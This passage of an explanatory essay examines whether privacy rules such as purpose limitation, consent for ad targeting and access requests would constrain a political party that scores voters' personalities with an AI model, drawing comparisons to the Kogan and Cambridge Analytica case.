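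Restrictions on friends' data would still matter, because a campaign needs text from the people it wants to score, and most voters have never written to a political party. A platform that lets outsiders copy its users' posts in bulk could supply that text, much as the friend permission supplied Likes.

Rules about how organisations use data would also still apply, at least in principle. People who wrote about potholes would not expect the party to assess their personality, so purpose limitation should prohibit this whichever model the party used. The advertising law would require the party to get their explicit consent before using the scores to target them online. However, it would allow personality targeting with that consent, because personality is not on the list of sensitive data. It also would not apply if a volunteer used the scores to decide what to say on the doorstep.

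These rules would be harder to enforce than they were in 2014. Kogan's project left behind payments, contracts, survey participants and requests to Facebook, and newspapers still took more than a year to report it. The party's employee would leave little more than a file of scores and perhaps a record with the model's provider. Residents could ask the party for all the data it held about them, including the scores, but they would first have to suspect that it had some. Even then, they might get an inadequate answer, as David Carroll did from Cambridge Analytica.
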